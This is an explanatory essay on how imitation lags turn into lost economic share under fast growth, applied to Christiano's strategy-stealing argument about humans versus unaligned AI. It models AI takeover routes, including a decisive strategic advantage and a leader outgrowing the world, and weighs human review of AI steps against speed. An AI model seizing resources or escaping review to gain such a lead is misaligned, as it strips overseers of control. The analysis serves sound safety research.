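# How delays in copying become losses of economic share when growth is fast

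## The strategy-stealing assumption and the time that copying takes

When a firm or a country finds a better way of making something, others copy it after a delay. Economists call that delay an imitation lag and have studied it since the early 1960s, mostly to explain trade between industrial countries. It also matters to people who think about advanced AI, some of whom expect AI to make the economy grow much faster than it does now. A follower that loses little from a delay when growth is slow may lose a great deal from the same delay when growth is fast. The size of that loss bears on an argument about whether people could keep most of their influence over the future in a world that also contains AI systems with other goals.

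Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the argument with a simple case in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). Unaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from those of people) controls 1% of the world's resources, and humans control the other 99%. He asked whether humans could then hope that at least 99% of the universe's resources will, in expectation, end up serving things humans like. The answer is not obvious, because such an AI may have a definite goal, while people do not yet know what they want in the long run.

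Christiano's hope rests on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size can use an analogous one to capture "a similar amount of flexible influence over the future". Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to do with it. Money is the easiest example, because an aligned AI can make the same investments as an unaligned one and send the returns to a different account. Christiano thinks the assumption is close enough to true to serve as a default, though not strictly true, and he spends most of the post on ways it could fail.

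The strategy-stealing assumption takes its name from an argument in game theory. In a symmetric two-player game where an extra move never hurts, the second player cannot have a guaranteed win, because the first player could make any opening move and then play the second player's winning strategy. The first player in that argument is a move ahead when using the copied strategy, but a group that copies a rival after a delay is a move behind.

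### Taylor's symmetry argument

The step from the assumption to the 99% comes from Jessica Taylor, who proved the underlying result in *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In a unit-sum game, each player submits an action, and the rules then divide one unit of "shares" among the players, with no share negative. The division may also depend on a feature of the environment that the players do not know. The game is symmetric, meaning that players who swap actions also swap payoffs.

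Taylor shows that a coalition with at least (k−1)/k of the players, for some whole number k above 1, can secure at least (k−1)/k of the shares in expectation if it knows everyone else's policy, whatever the unknown feature turns out to be. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, for choosing the members' actions. In Christiano's case, k = 100. The humans divide into 99 groups, each the size of the AI's 1%, and each group independently draws its actions from the AI's policy. All 100 groups are then in the same position and expect the same amount, so the AI can expect at most one hundredth of the total, and the humans get the rest.

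The result concerns expected shares, so it allows one group to take everything, provided that each group is equally likely to win. It also guarantees the majority no more than its proportional share, as Taylor agreed in reply to a commenter. The guarantee therefore has no margin to absorb losses from other sources.

This game does not model time. The players submit their actions once, and the majority knows the minority's policy before it chooses. If time were added by letting an action include a date, such as "start using method M in January", human groups that learned of M only the following January could not take the same action as the AI. They could still use M just as skilfully, but not from the same starting date. This would break the symmetry that the proof depends on, because the proof requires a copied action to give the copier as large a payoff as the original gave the originator.

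Taylor points to a related gap. In the real world, the best way to gather resources depends on an agent's circumstances, so an "action" in the model has to mean a way of turning those circumstances into a plan. She thinks it is unclear how to interpret another agent's policy in that form to copy it. One of those circumstances is when the agent arrives. If someone buys the best sites for power plants before prices rise, a later buyer can copy the strategy in every detail and still earn less from it.

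### Delay among the known failures

Christiano lists eleven ways in which the assumption could fail. They are:

- failure to align AI at all;
- drift of values between generations;
- institutions that pursue agendas of their own;
- the physical fragility of humans;
- people's openness to manipulation;
- ideas that persuade more easily than better ones;
- bargaining by threat;
- recklessness;
- unequal ability to coordinate;
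- complications from simulated civilisations;
- human preferences for things other than long-run influence.

None of these is a plain delay, in which humans are able and willing to use a strategy and simply begin later.

Two entries in Christiano's list come close to describing a delay in copying. The entry on alignment would involve a delay if aligning a system took an extra year, but Christiano mainly discusses whether humans can build aligned systems at all. The entry on other preferences gives a numerical example that works somewhat like a delay. If the AI puts all its resources into influencing the future and humans put in only a tenth of theirs, the AI might end up with about 10% of the influence instead of 1%. Christiano regards this as a one-time advantage that doesn't change the basic dynamics. The final split depends heavily on whether those who copy late also lose share only once,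 or lose it again with every new method.

He does consider delay elsewhere, but dismisses it. Colonising space sooner would bring more resources within reach, but the difference is small because astronomical events take billions of years and human decisions move the date by only decades. This seems right for a delay that everyone shares. But if one party is delayed and its rival is not, the division of the resources changes, and a few decades (or months) can matter to that division even if they hardly affect the total.

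In the comments under the post, Wei Dai raised the possibility of strategies that an aligned AI can neither observe nor understand. Christiano replied that he pictures the aligned AI using whatever procedure the unaligned AI used to find the strategy, rather than watching its rival and copying. If that works, the aligned AI need not spend time detecting and decoding what its rival did, and two equally capable searchers might find the same method in the same week. The aligned AI would still need time for testing, permission and construction before the method ran at full effect. Dai also wrote that time might be "of the essence", by which he meant that some decisions may have to come early as measured by the computation the parties have used, rather than by the calendar.

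### Where the term "imitation lag" comes from

The economist Michael Posner was probably the first to write of an "international imitation lag", in 1961, according to *The Role of Private Business in the International Diffusion of Technology* (1974), a history of how companies carried techniques across borders. In *International trade and technical change*, Posner wanted to explain why countries with much the same land, labour and capital trade manufactured goods with each other. He argued that when a firm invents a new good, its country exports it until producers abroad learn to make it.

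Posner divides the lag into three periods. The first is the time producers take to see a foreign innovation as the threat a domestic one would be (the foreign reaction lag). The second is the time they take to respond, which is longer where competition in the industry is weak (the domestic reaction lag). The third is the time they need to adapt equipment and skills to the new method (the learning period). Posner notes that the learning period would be infinite if the imitating country had no comparable industry.

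Posner compares this total with a demand lag, the time that buyers in the second country need before they accept the foreign product as a substitute for their own. Trade occurs only if the imitation lag is longer than the demand lag, and it lasts for the difference between them. If the imitation lag is eighteen months and the demand lag is six, the follower imports the good for a year. If the two figures are reversed, it never imports the good. A follower can therefore copy late and lose nothing if its buyers take even longer to accept the foreign product. Posner also argues that a late copy may be less profitable than the original. The innovator adds capacity while the imitators are learning, and by the time they are ready it may have filled so much of the market that they do better to move into another line of business. This effect is weaker where demand for the new product is large and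 the innovator expands slowly. Posner said that he had made no systematic attempt to test his theory.

Here, the leader is the party that first uses a productive method, and the follower is the party that uses it later. The imitation lag (τ) is the calendar time between the leader's use of the method and the follower's equally effective use of it, whether the follower copied the method, bought it or found it independently.

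### Growth, share and odds

The growth rate (g) is the proportional rate at which output rises, measured continuously. An economy with g = 0.0277 per year ends each year with about 2.8% more output than it began with. The doubling time (T) is how long output takes to double at the current rate. It equals ln 2 / g, or roughly 0.693 / g, which is 25 years for this economy.

A group's share (f) is its fraction of total output or resources. If it produces 20 units out of 100, its share is 0.2. Its odds are its output divided by everyone else's, or f/(1−f), which here is 20/80 = 0.25. If humans have 99% of resources, their odds are 99.

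Lost ground is easier to measure in odds, the ratio of a group's output to the rest of the world's, than in shares. When a group's relative output halves, its odds halve whatever its starting share, but the fall in its share depends on where it started. A group with half of the world's output would drop to a third, while Christiano's humans would drop only from 99% to about 98%. This is one reason why a large majority can look safe for some time while it is losing ground.

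A group whose share of the economy shrinks can still grow richer every year if the economy grows fast enough. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* compares humans alongside AI to Americans alongside a rising China, who are better off in absolute terms so long as there is no conflict. On this view, humans still lose something because they also care about their "fraction of influence over the future". Someone who cares only about living standards would not count most of the losses discussed here as losses.

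### Why the lag is counted in doublings

How much a leader grows during a one-year copying delay depends on how fast the economy doubles. If it doubles every 25 years, a leader growing at that rate expands by about 2.8%, or 0.04 of a doubling, while the follower catches up. If it doubles every month, the leader goes through twelve doublings and ends the year with 4,096 times its initial output. A follower in the slow economy would have to be 300 years late for its leader to grow that much, while a delay of only about 30 hours in the fast economy would be enough for the leader to grow by 2.8%.

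The useful measure is therefore the lag in doublings (n), the number of times the leader's output doubled during the lag. With steady growth, n = τ/T. In the simplest case, where the follower's output doesn't grow during the lag, each doubling halves the follower's odds. But real followers usually keep growing with their old methods, and the leader may owe only part of its growth to the method they lack. So n measures how much the leader grew, and calculating the follower's loss from it requires further assumptions.

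Trade economists found the same interaction between delay and speed, but in costs rather than shares. Grossman and Helpman (1995), in *Technological Determinants of Trade*, describe a model by Paul Krugman in which one country trails another by the same fixed number of years in every industry, while the labour needed per unit of output falls faster in some industries than in others. If the gap is twenty years, the follower needs about 22% more labour than the leader for a good whose labour requirement falls at 1% a year, and more than seven times as much for one whose requirement falls at 10% a year. The leader therefore specialises in goods whose labour requirements fall quickly, and the follower in goods whose requirements fall slowly.

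### Countries, companies, and humans with aligned AI

The follower can be a country, a company, or humans who rely on aligned AI, and the lag means something a little different in each case. In *Technology diffusion*, Stokey (2021) separates the spread of methods among producers within a country from their spread across borders. A country's lag involves both.

The date on which a country has caught up depends on what counts as using a technology. *The Role of Private Business in the International Diffusion of Technology* illustrates this with British machine-made cotton cloth in India. One test is whether a single plant with Indian owners and managers, and mostly Indian technicians, produces such cloth efficiently. Another, which gives a longer lag, is whether, say, half of India's textile output comes from modern Indian mills. A foreign-owned factory in India would satisfy neither test.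 When a country trails in one industry in Posner's model, its price level falls relative to the leader's, for instance through devaluation, and its other goods become cheap enough to export.

A company has more direct ways to catch up. *Catching Up and Falling Behind*, a study of how American know-how reached German machine tool makers, lists reverse engineering, visiting exhibitions and foreign firms, reading patent specifications, and hiring foreign craftsmen and engineers. Firms that learn this way may later develop innovations of their own. A company can also switch to a different industry, and its owners can invest elsewhere, so they need not lose money when the company loses share.

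Humans with aligned AI cannot move to another industry, because the share at stake is their share of all resources and of the influence that comes with them. Taylor's argument also works only if 99 separate groups play as well as the AI does, so one laboratory matching the AI's method promptly is not enough if most of the human economy takes another year. The Indian case suggests that the better measure is the date when the method has spread through most of what humans own.

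Their lag also includes the time people take to decide what their AI may do, a delay that ordinary firms don't have. Dai compared the situation to playing chess against a superhuman program. A player may see that the opponent is getting the better position but be unable to stop this without handing every move to a program of their own. Dai was writing about competence, but the same choice affects speed. People who review each important step will act later than an AI that needs no review. If they stop reviewing to go faster, they must rely more heavily on the alignment of their own systems.

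## How a fixed delay turns into a loss of share

Suppose two countries each produce 100 units a year and double their output every 25 years. The leader then adopts methods that double its output every three months, and the follower adopts the same methods, equally well, one year later. By that time the leader's output has doubled four times, to a rate of 1,600 units a year, while the follower, which kept growing at its old pace, produces about 103. From then on, both economies double every three months.

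After another year the leader produces 25,600 units and the follower about 1,645. The absolute gap has grown from about 1,500 units to nearly 24,000, but the leader's output is still 15.6 times the follower's. The follower's share fell from half of the total to 6% during its year of delay, then stayed at that level.

### Deriving the loss

Write the leader's output at time t as L(t). If it doubles every T years, then L(t) = L(0) × 2^(t/T). A follower that retraces the leader's path τ years later has an output of F(t) = c × L(t − τ), where c allows for a difference in size between the two economies. Dividing one by the other gives:

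F(t) / L(t) = c × 2^(−τ/T)

Without a lag, the ratio F/L would be c, so the lag multiplies the leader's relative advantage by 2^(τ/T), or 2^n. The ratio doesn't depend on the date t, so it stays constant once both economies are doubling at the same pace. If the leader and the follower together make up the whole economy, F/L is the follower's share expressed as odds, and the lag divides those odds by 2^n. The follower's new share is the new odds divided by one plus the new odds.

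The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo described the same pattern in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (2021). In it, he corrected his earlier argument that an AI project could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), a lead large enough to take over the world, even in a "soft takeoff", a transition like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. In his toy model, projects discover ideas, and each makes progress in proportion to the number of ideas it can use. If all projects keep their ideas to themselves, the leader's advantage in ideas grows but its advantage in time does not. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars that accelerate onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them increases, but the second car still passes each point three seconds after the first.

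Most followers were already behind before growth sped up, and their existing shares reflect that. The extra loss from faster growth therefore depends on how much n has changed:

extra loss factor = 2^(new τ/T − old τ/T)

For a one-year lag in an economy that doubles every 25 years, the correction is only 0.04 of a doubling, which is why the leader in the opening example finishes 15.6 times ahead rather than 16. The correction matters more when the old lag was long. A country that is 20 years behind when output doubles every 25 years is 0.8 doublings behind, so it already produces only 57% of what it would with no lag. If the doubling time fell to ten years and the lag stayed at 20 years, n would rise to 2 and the country's odds would fall by a factor of about 2.3, compared with 4 without the correction. If the lag instead shortened to eight years as the doubling time fell, n would still be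 0.8 and the country's odds would not fall.

### A one-year lag at different speeds

The table below applies the formula to a lag of one year. It leaves out the small correction for an earlier lag.

| Doubling time | Lag in doublings (n) | Follower's output relative to no lag | Final share of a group that starts at 50% | Final share of a group that starts at 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 years | 0.04 | 97% | 49.3% | 99.0% |
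| 10 years | 0.1 | 93% | 48.3% | 98.9% |
| 2 years | 0.5 | 71% | 41.4% | 98.6% |
| 1 year | 1 | 50% | 33.3% | 98.0% |
| 3 months | 4 | 6% | 5.9% | 86.1% |
| 1 month | 12 | 0.02% | 0.02% | 2.4% |

If the doubling time is a month, the group that starts with 99% of output, like the humans in Christiano's example, loses almost 97 percentage points. Most of that loss comes in the second half of the year. It still has 93% after three months and 61% after six, but only 16% after nine.

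Tom Davidson works through a similar case in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He imagines a company that has a temporary monopoly on the best AI and $1 trillion of physical capital, such as factories and robots. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. If the company's capital doubles every month and its rivals need nine months to catch up, the company ends with $512 trillion. The nine doublings cut the rest of the world's odds from 400 to 0.78 and its share of capital from 99.8% to 44%.

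Davidson would bet against capital doubling that fast immediately after the arrival of AGI (AI that can do the full range of human cognitive work). He estimates that doubling would take about a year at that point. The company would then grow only to about $1.7 trillion in nine months, and the rest of the world would keep 99.6%. He later added that the faster case seems more plausible to him starting from the end of a software intelligence explosion, a period when AI rapidly improves AI software without needing much more hardware.

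### Nelson and Phelps's two models

So far we have assumed that every method reaches the follower exactly τ late. Economists have also used a milder assumption, and at high growth rates the two give very different answers. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) presents a model of each kind to study what education contributes when production methods keep changing. American farmers with more schooling tended to adopt profitable innovations earlier, and Nelson and Phelps thought this was because they could judge new techniques from what they read. A farmer with less schooling was prudent to wait until better-educated friends had tried a technique successfully.

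Both models distinguish the technology in use from a "theoretical" level, which producers would reach if new techniques spread instantly. The theoretical level grows at a constant rate. Nelson and Phelps wrote about a single economy, but the same mathematics applies to two rivals if the leader operates at the theoretical level and the follower trails behind it.

In the fixed-lag model, the technology in use today equals the theoretical level of some years ago, and this lag is shorter where managers are better educated. The follower's level relative to the leader's is e^(−gτ), or equivalently 2^(−τ/T). Nelson and Phelps point out that education, which shortens the lag, has a higher return the faster technology advances, and in this model has no return if technology stands still. Cutting one day from the lag raises the follower's level by less than 0.01% when output doubles every 25 years,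 and by about 2.3% when it doubles every month.

Nelson and Phelps found this model "not altogether satisfactory" because they thought it unreasonable for the lag to be the same however profitable the unused techniques are. A producer would presumably try harder to learn a technique that multiplied output by a thousand than one that raised it by 3%.

In their alternative, which can be called the gap-closing model, the follower closes a constant fraction φ of the gap per unit of time:

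dF/dt = φ × (L − F)

A wider gap therefore makes the follower advance faster. If the follower starts close to the leader, it has little to copy and grows more slowly than the leader does. The gap then widens until the follower is growing at the leader's rate g, and after that the ratio between them stays constant. At that point the follower's output is rising by gF per unit of time, so gF = φ(L − F). Rearranging gives:

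F / L = φ / (φ + g)

The mean lag in this model is 1/φ, so a mean lag of one year means φ = 1 per year. If output doubles every month, g is 12 × 0.693, or about 8.3 per year. The follower then settles at 1/9.3 of the leader's level, or about 11%. In the fixed-lag model, the follower is at 0.02% of the leader's level, about 440 times lower. The next table compares the two models for a mean lag of one year, treating the level of technology as if it were output.

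| Doubling time | Follower's level relative to the leader's, fixed lag | The same, gap-closing | Final share of a group that starts at 99%, fixed lag | The same, gap-closing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 years | 97.3% | 97.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| 1 year | 50% | 59% | 98.0% | 98.3% |
| 3 months | 6% | 27% | 86.1% | 96.3% |
| 1 month | 0.02% | 11% | 2.4% | 91.4% |

When output doubles every 25 years, the two models give nearly the same result, so data on output levels from ordinary times would not show which one holds when growth is fast. The models also give similar results at the start of a fast period. With monthly doublings, a follower that begins level with the leader falls to about half of the leader's level in the first month under either model. After six months, the follower is at 12% of the leader's level in the gap-closing model, close to where it will settle, but at 1.6%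 and still falling in the fixed-lag model.

The difference becomes extreme for very long lags. If the leader doubles every month, a mean lag of ten years is 120 doublings. The gap-closing follower would still have about 1.2% of the leader's level, while the fixed-lag follower would have less than one part in 10^36.

### Why a spread of lags softens the loss

In the gap-closing model, the follower in effect has the same chance each week of obtaining any improvement it still lacks. With a mean lag of one year, it obtains 8% of improvements within a month, 63% within a year and 95% within three years. More than a third therefore arrive later than they would under a fixed one-year lag.

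Improvements that reach a follower early matter much more than those that arrive late. When output doubles every month, half of the leader's current level comes from improvements made in the past month, and almost 94% from those made in the past four months. A follower that is a year behind on everything has none of these recent improvements. The gap-closing follower has a small fraction of them, and that fraction accounts for about four-fifths of the level it has reached.

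A simpler case gives almost the same result. Suppose a follower copies a tenth of all improvements immediately and the rest after about 13 months, so the mean lag is again one year. If the leader's level doubles every month, the follower's level settles at 10% of the leader's. The improvements copied late add less than 0.01 percentage points to that figure.

The mean lag is a poor guide to the loss of share when growth is fast, because 2^(−τ/T) falls steeply at first and then flattens out. If output doubles every month, an improvement that arrives after one month is worth half of what it would be worth with no delay, and one that arrives after twelve months is worth almost nothing. Bringing one improvement forward from month 12 to month 1 therefore gains a lot, while pushing another back from month 12 to month 23 loses hardly anything, even though the two changes together leave the mean lag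 the same. It is more useful to know how much the follower copies in the first few doublings.

The gap-closing model is probably too generous to the follower, because it lets some improvements arrive with no delay. Nelson and Phelps suggested combining their two models, so that adoption would depend both on how long a technique has existed and on how profitable it is. One simple combination is a minimum delay followed by a further delay that varies. If the follower needs at least three months for any method and a further nine months on average, the mean delay is still one year. At monthly doublings, though, the follower's level falls from 11% of the leader's to 1.7%, and a group that starts with a 99% share ends with 63%. If the minimum is six months and the further delay averages six, the level is 0.3% and the group ends with 23%. Testing, permission and construction could each impose a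 minimum delay.

The softening also depends on having many separate improvements, so that those the follower gets early can partly make up for those it lacks. Fast growth might instead rest on one indispensable method, such as a design for robots that build more robots. A follower cannot start without the design, and after getting it, the follower still has to build up its stock of machines. Suppose the date it gets the design is uncertain, with the same mean delay of one year and the same spread. Its expected output is still 11% of what it would have been with no delay, but only because it has a small chance of getting the design almost at once. There is a 50% chance that its output is less than 0.3% of the no-delay level.

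If the follower is a large population rather than a single organisation, some of its members will probably get the indispensable method early. Suppose Christiano's humans are divided into many groups, with the same spread of lags as before and output doubling every month. Together they keep about 91% of output, but the 15% of groups that got the method within two months would end up with 79% of everything humans produce. Humanity could therefore keep most of its share of output even if most groups lost nearly all of theirs.

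### Krugman's model of innovation and copying

Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Innovation, Technology Transfer, and the World Distribution of Income*, used assumptions that lead to the same expression, although his subject was trade between rich and poor countries. In his model a group of rich countries, the North, invents new products, and a group of poorer ones, the South, learns to make them later. (This is not the Krugman model in which one country trails another by the same number of years in every industry.)

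Grossman and Helpman (1989), in *Endogenous Product Cycles*, restate the model in two lines. The total number of products grows at a rate g. Per unit of time, the South learns to make a fraction μ of the products that only the North can make so far. Let s be the fraction of all products that the South can make. For s to hold steady, the South's own list must also grow at rate g, which requires gs = μ(1 − s). Therefore:

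s = μ / (μ + g)

This is Nelson and Phelps's ratio with μ in place of φ. If the mean lag is one year and the number of products doubles every month, the South can make about 11% of them.

The fraction s is a share of products, not of income, which also depends on wages. In Krugman's model, faster innovation raises the North's wage relative to the South's. This relative wage falls if copying speeds up or if the North's labour force grows relative to the South's.

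Grossman and Helpman changed the model so that g and μ result from how much firms choose to spend on inventing and on reverse engineering. A change in the size of the two labour forces then alters both rates, and relative wages move in the opposite direction to Krugman's prediction. This is a reason for caution about all the calculations above, which hold the lag, or the speed of copying, constant while the growth rate rises 300-fold. A change that large would surely affect how much effort followers put into copying.

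In Grossman and Helpman's version, firms in the South choose at random which Northern product to copy next. In the long run, each uncopied product therefore faces the same risk of being copied at every moment, and the lags have the same spread as in the gap-closing model. They mention a rival 1987 model by Paul Segerstrom and colleagues that uses the fixed-lag assumption, with technology passing to the other country automatically and at no cost after a fixed period. Neither assumption is based on measurements of lags during very fast growth, since no economy has ever doubled in size in a month.

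### What the formulas assume

All these results assume that the follower grows as fast as the leader once it has the same methods, that a larger economy gets no advantage from its size, and that the growth rate levels off after its initial rise. If the growth rate kept rising, as in hyperbolic growth (where output would become infinite at a finite date), a fixed lag would cover more and more doublings.

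The fixed-lag formula also assumes that faster progress leaves the lag unchanged. Kokotajlo corrected himself on this point, because he had treated a lead in ideas as a lead in time. A project with ten more ideas than its rival is a year ahead if the rival finds ten ideas a year, but only about five weeks ahead if the rival finds a hundred a year. If the leader finds just 10% of its new ideas itself and takes the other 90% from discoveries open to everyone, faster progress helps both projects and the lead in time shrinks. The formula with constant τ fits best where the leader makes most of its own discoveries and keeps them to itself.

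Copying is also assumed to be complete. If the follower's version of every method yields 20% less output, its odds fall by a further 20% and then stay there. Slower growth is more serious. If the copied methods let the follower double only every five weeks while the leader doubles every month, the follower keeps losing share for as long as the difference lasts.

Trade is also missing from the models, apart from the wage effects in the product models. A follower may be able to buy what it cannot yet make, which would let it start using a method sooner even if it took just as long to master it. Forethought's essay describes American AI systems telling workers in Germany how to build advanced robots in existing factories, so the robots would be in Germany from the start. A single AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gain, whereas competition among several companies might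 leave most of it to the German firms. Trade could therefore bring the follower new methods early and still leave it with a small share of the income.

Conflict could change the outcome in either direction. Davidson sets aside military dominance and military intervention, and the formulas here also assume that nobody stops either party from growing. A leader far enough ahead could prevent the follower from ever using the method, which would make the lag infinite. But the follower might act first. If the leader's output doubles every month, a follower that starts with 99% of output still produces more than the leader for the first six months. It would therefore have some time to slow the leader down or force it to share the method, if it recognised the danger early enough.

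## When the losses compound

A follower's loss from copying late also depends on whether the method raises output once or raises its growth rate. If it raises the growth rate, the loss remains after the follower has copied the method.

### Methods that raise output once

Suppose a new factory layout raises output by 10% and has no effect on later growth. The leader adopts it now and the follower adopts it a year later. During that year, the leader's output relative to the follower's is 10% higher than before. Then the follower makes the same gain, and the ratio returns to its old value. The follower's total loss is a tenth of one year's output.

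Economists call this a level effect. It brings only temporary growth, whereas a growth effect changes the long-run growth rate. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the UK's official economic forecaster, draws this distinction in *The fiscal mix and output*.

Ordinary growth can consist entirely of level effects. If each new method raises output by 1% and the leader finds ten a year, a follower with a one-year lag has a constant backlog of ten methods, because it finishes copying an old method each time the leader finds a new one. The follower produces about 91% of what it would with no lag. Christiano's idea of a one-time advantage therefore describes late copying fairly well while the pace of discovery is steady. If the leader began to find a hundred methods a year, the backlog would grow to a hundred over the following year, and the follower's relative output would fall to 37% and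 stay there.

### Methods that raise the growth rate

Now suppose a method raises the leader's growth rate from 3% to 10% a year, perhaps because machines can build more machines with less human labour. The follower keeps growing at 3% until it adopts the method five years later. From then on both economies grow at 10%, so the follower's output relative to the leader's stays at about 70% of its initial level.

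In general, if the method adds Δg to the growth rate and the follower adopts it τ years late, the leader grows faster by Δg for τ years. The follower then keeps this fraction of its former relative output:

e^(−Δg·τ)

Analysts of tax reform have to separate level effects from growth effects for a similar reason. The Tax Policy Center's *Comparing Estimates of the Macroeconomic Effects of Tax Policy* explains that a higher growth rate compounds, so it raises future output much more than the same percentage change in the level of output.

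It is often hard to tell in advance whether a method will raise growth permanently or only temporarily. The OBR notes that in endogenous growth theory, which explains technical progress from within the economy, investment and education can raise growth permanently, while in neoclassical theory the extra growth is temporary. The difference matters to a follower because, if the leader's growth rate returned to 3% after ten years, the follower would still have five years of 10% growth to come and would recover all its losses in that time.

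### A series of accelerations

When several methods each raise the growth rate, the follower's losses multiply. With the same lag for every method, the fractions e^(−Δg·τ) combine into:

e^(−τ(g_end − g_start))

This is the earlier correction for an existing lag, written in growth rates instead of doublings. The total loss depends only on the first and last growth rates, so one large jump causes the same loss as many small steps. The table shows the steps for a follower that is always six months late, in a world where output at first doubles every 25 years.

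| Doubling time falls to | Relative output kept in this step | Relative output kept since the start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 years | 98% | 98% |
| 2 years | 87% | 85% |
| 1 year | 84% | 72% |
| 6 months | 71% | 51% |
| 3 months | 50% | 25% |
| 1 month | 6% | 1.6% |

After the first three steps, a follower could conclude that a six-month lag is tolerable, because growth has sped up 25-fold and the follower still has 72% of its former relative output. The later step from a three-month to a one-month doubling time cuts relative output by a larger factor than all the earlier steps combined, because it adds about 5.5 to the annual growth rate, twice as much as they did together.

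If lags differ between methods, each lag counts in proportion to how much its method raises growth. A follower that was six months late with every earlier method but only one month late with the last would keep 16% instead of 1.6%.

The gap-closing model of Nelson and Phelps, in which some improvements reach the follower almost at once, gives a smaller loss here too. With a mean lag of six months, the follower keeps 75% of its relative output when the doubling time falls to one year and 20% when it falls to one month.

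There is some historical evidence that long lags cause larger losses as growth picks up. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, Comin and Mestieri (2017) estimated how 25 major technologies of the past two centuries spread through 139 countries. The average adoption lag was 42 years. Their model gives the fixed-lag formula again, since productivity on a steady growth path is proportional to e^((σ+γ)(t−D)), where σ+γ is its growth rate and D is the lag.

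Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Comin and Mestieri find that differences in adoption lags explain a significant part of the divergence in the nineteenth century. The formula implies this would happen if the leaders' growth was speeding up. For example, a country that stayed 50 years behind while the leaders' growth rose from 0.2% to 1.5% a year would lose nearly half of its income relative to theirs.

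The twentieth century fits this pattern less well, because incomes continued to diverge even though adoption lags shortened more in poor countries than in rich ones. Comin and Mestieri attribute the divergence to differences in how intensively countries used technologies after adopting them. Non-Western countries on average used them about half as intensively as Western ones, and the gap was wider for newer technologies. A follower can therefore shorten its lag and still fall further behind if it copies each new technology less completely than the last.

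### When the ratio stops changing

A follower with a constant lag loses economic share only while growth is accelerating. Once both economies double at the same pace, however fast, the ratio between them stays constant.

If the leader's growth rate stops rising today, a follower that copies with a delay of τ will not reach the same rate until τ from now, and its output relative to the leader's will keep falling until then. When the leader slows down, the follower regains relative output because it is still growing at the leader's earlier, faster rate. By then, however, it may have lost resources that it can't win back.

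### Growth that speeds up as the economy gets larger

In the calculations so far, the growth rate eventually settles. Some models have no such resting point, because a larger economy also grows faster.

David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, written for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, shows how this can happen with a small example. An economy has one unit each of labour, physical capital, human capital (education and skills) and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four inputs. Twice the labour and capital, used twice as efficiently, produce four units. With four times as much to reinvest, the economy adds four units to each input in the next generation instead of one. Each input rises from two to six, and output rises to 36. After another generation, output reaches 1,764.

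A follower that retraces this path one generation late is behind by a factor of 4, then 9, then 49, although its lag never changes. This result depends on reinvestment in technology. In Robert Solow's growth models, technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of how much the economy produces, so growth settles to a steady rate and a follower with a fixed lag stays behind by a constant factor.

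The simplest equation with this feedback makes the growth rate proportional to output, so that dY/dt = kY². Davidson uses its solution in his essay for Forethought:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0·t)

Here Y0 is output at the start and k is a constant. This is hyperbolic growth. The denominator reaches zero at t* = 1/(kY0), when output would become infinite. Equivalently, Y(t) = 1/(k(t* − t)), so output is inversely proportional to the time left before t*. If eight years are left, the next three doublings take four years, two years and one year.

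A difference in size then amounts to a lag in time. If the leader has eight years left, a country with half its output has sixteen, so it will reach every level of output eight years after the leader does. The lag stays at eight years, but the ratio of their outputs grows. Four years later, the leader has four years left and the follower has twelve, so the leader's output is three times as large.

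Let τ be the lag and R the time the leader has left. The follower has R + τ left, so the leader's advantage is (R + τ)/R, or 1 + τ/R. The leader's output was half its present level when it had 2R left, so its latest doubling took exactly R. If D is the length of that doubling:

leader's advantage = 1 + τ/D

The next table compares this with steady growth for a lag of 12 months.

| Length of the leader's latest doubling (D) | Leader's doublings in the past 12 months, hyperbolic | Leader's advantage, hyperbolic | Leader's advantage, steady growth |
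| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12 months | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 months | 2.3 | 5 | 16 |
| 1 month | 3.7 | 13 | 4,096 |

The factor of 4,096 would require the leader to have doubled twelve times in the past year. Hyperbolic growth rules this out because earlier doublings were slower. The latest took one month, the one before took two and the one before that took four, for a total of seven months. The remaining five months fall within a doubling that took eight. The leader therefore doubled about 3.7 times during the lag, which is growth by a factor of 13.

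Dividing the lag by today's doubling time therefore overstates the leader's advantage whenever growth was slower during the lag than it is now. The error is even larger if T comes from the current growth rate, because growth also sped up during the latest doubling. A leader whose latest doubling took a month is now growing fast enough to double in about 21 days, and the steady formula would then put its advantage at a factor of roughly 163,000.

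Suppose each of Christiano's 99 human groups starts as large as the AI and retraces its path a year late. When the AI's latest doubling has taken a month, the groups together have 88% of output if growth was hyperbolic and 2.4% if the AI had been doubling monthly all year. They lose less under hyperbolic growth only because little of the fast growth has happened yet, and two weeks later the AI's advantage over each group is nearly twice as large.

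Hyperbolic growth also changes the result for methods that raise output only once. When output feeds back into growth, copying such a method late can cause a lasting and growing loss. If two equal economies have ten years left before t* and the leader adopts a method that adds 10% to output, its remaining time falls to 9.09 years. A year later, the leader has 8.09 years left. The follower has nine, and adopting the method then cuts this to 8.18, so it remains about 33 days behind. At first, this makes a difference of only 1% in output, but by the time the leader's latest doubling takes a month, the leader is twice as large.

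### Davidson's Superexponential Growth Argument

Davidson uses the hyperbolic equation to argue that one country could outgrow all the others without attacking them. He calls this the Superexponential Growth Argument. Superexponential growth is growth whose rate keeps rising, and he sees good reason to expect it once AI can automate both cognitive and physical work. An economy could then use its output to build more AI systems and robots, whose labour would produce more output. Davidson acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly.

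The argument begins with countries that neither trade nor learn from each other. They all follow the same growth equation but start at different sizes, so the largest grows fastest and eventually produces more than 99% of world output. Since no country copies another, the lag in this case is the extra time a smaller economy needs to reach the same size on its own.

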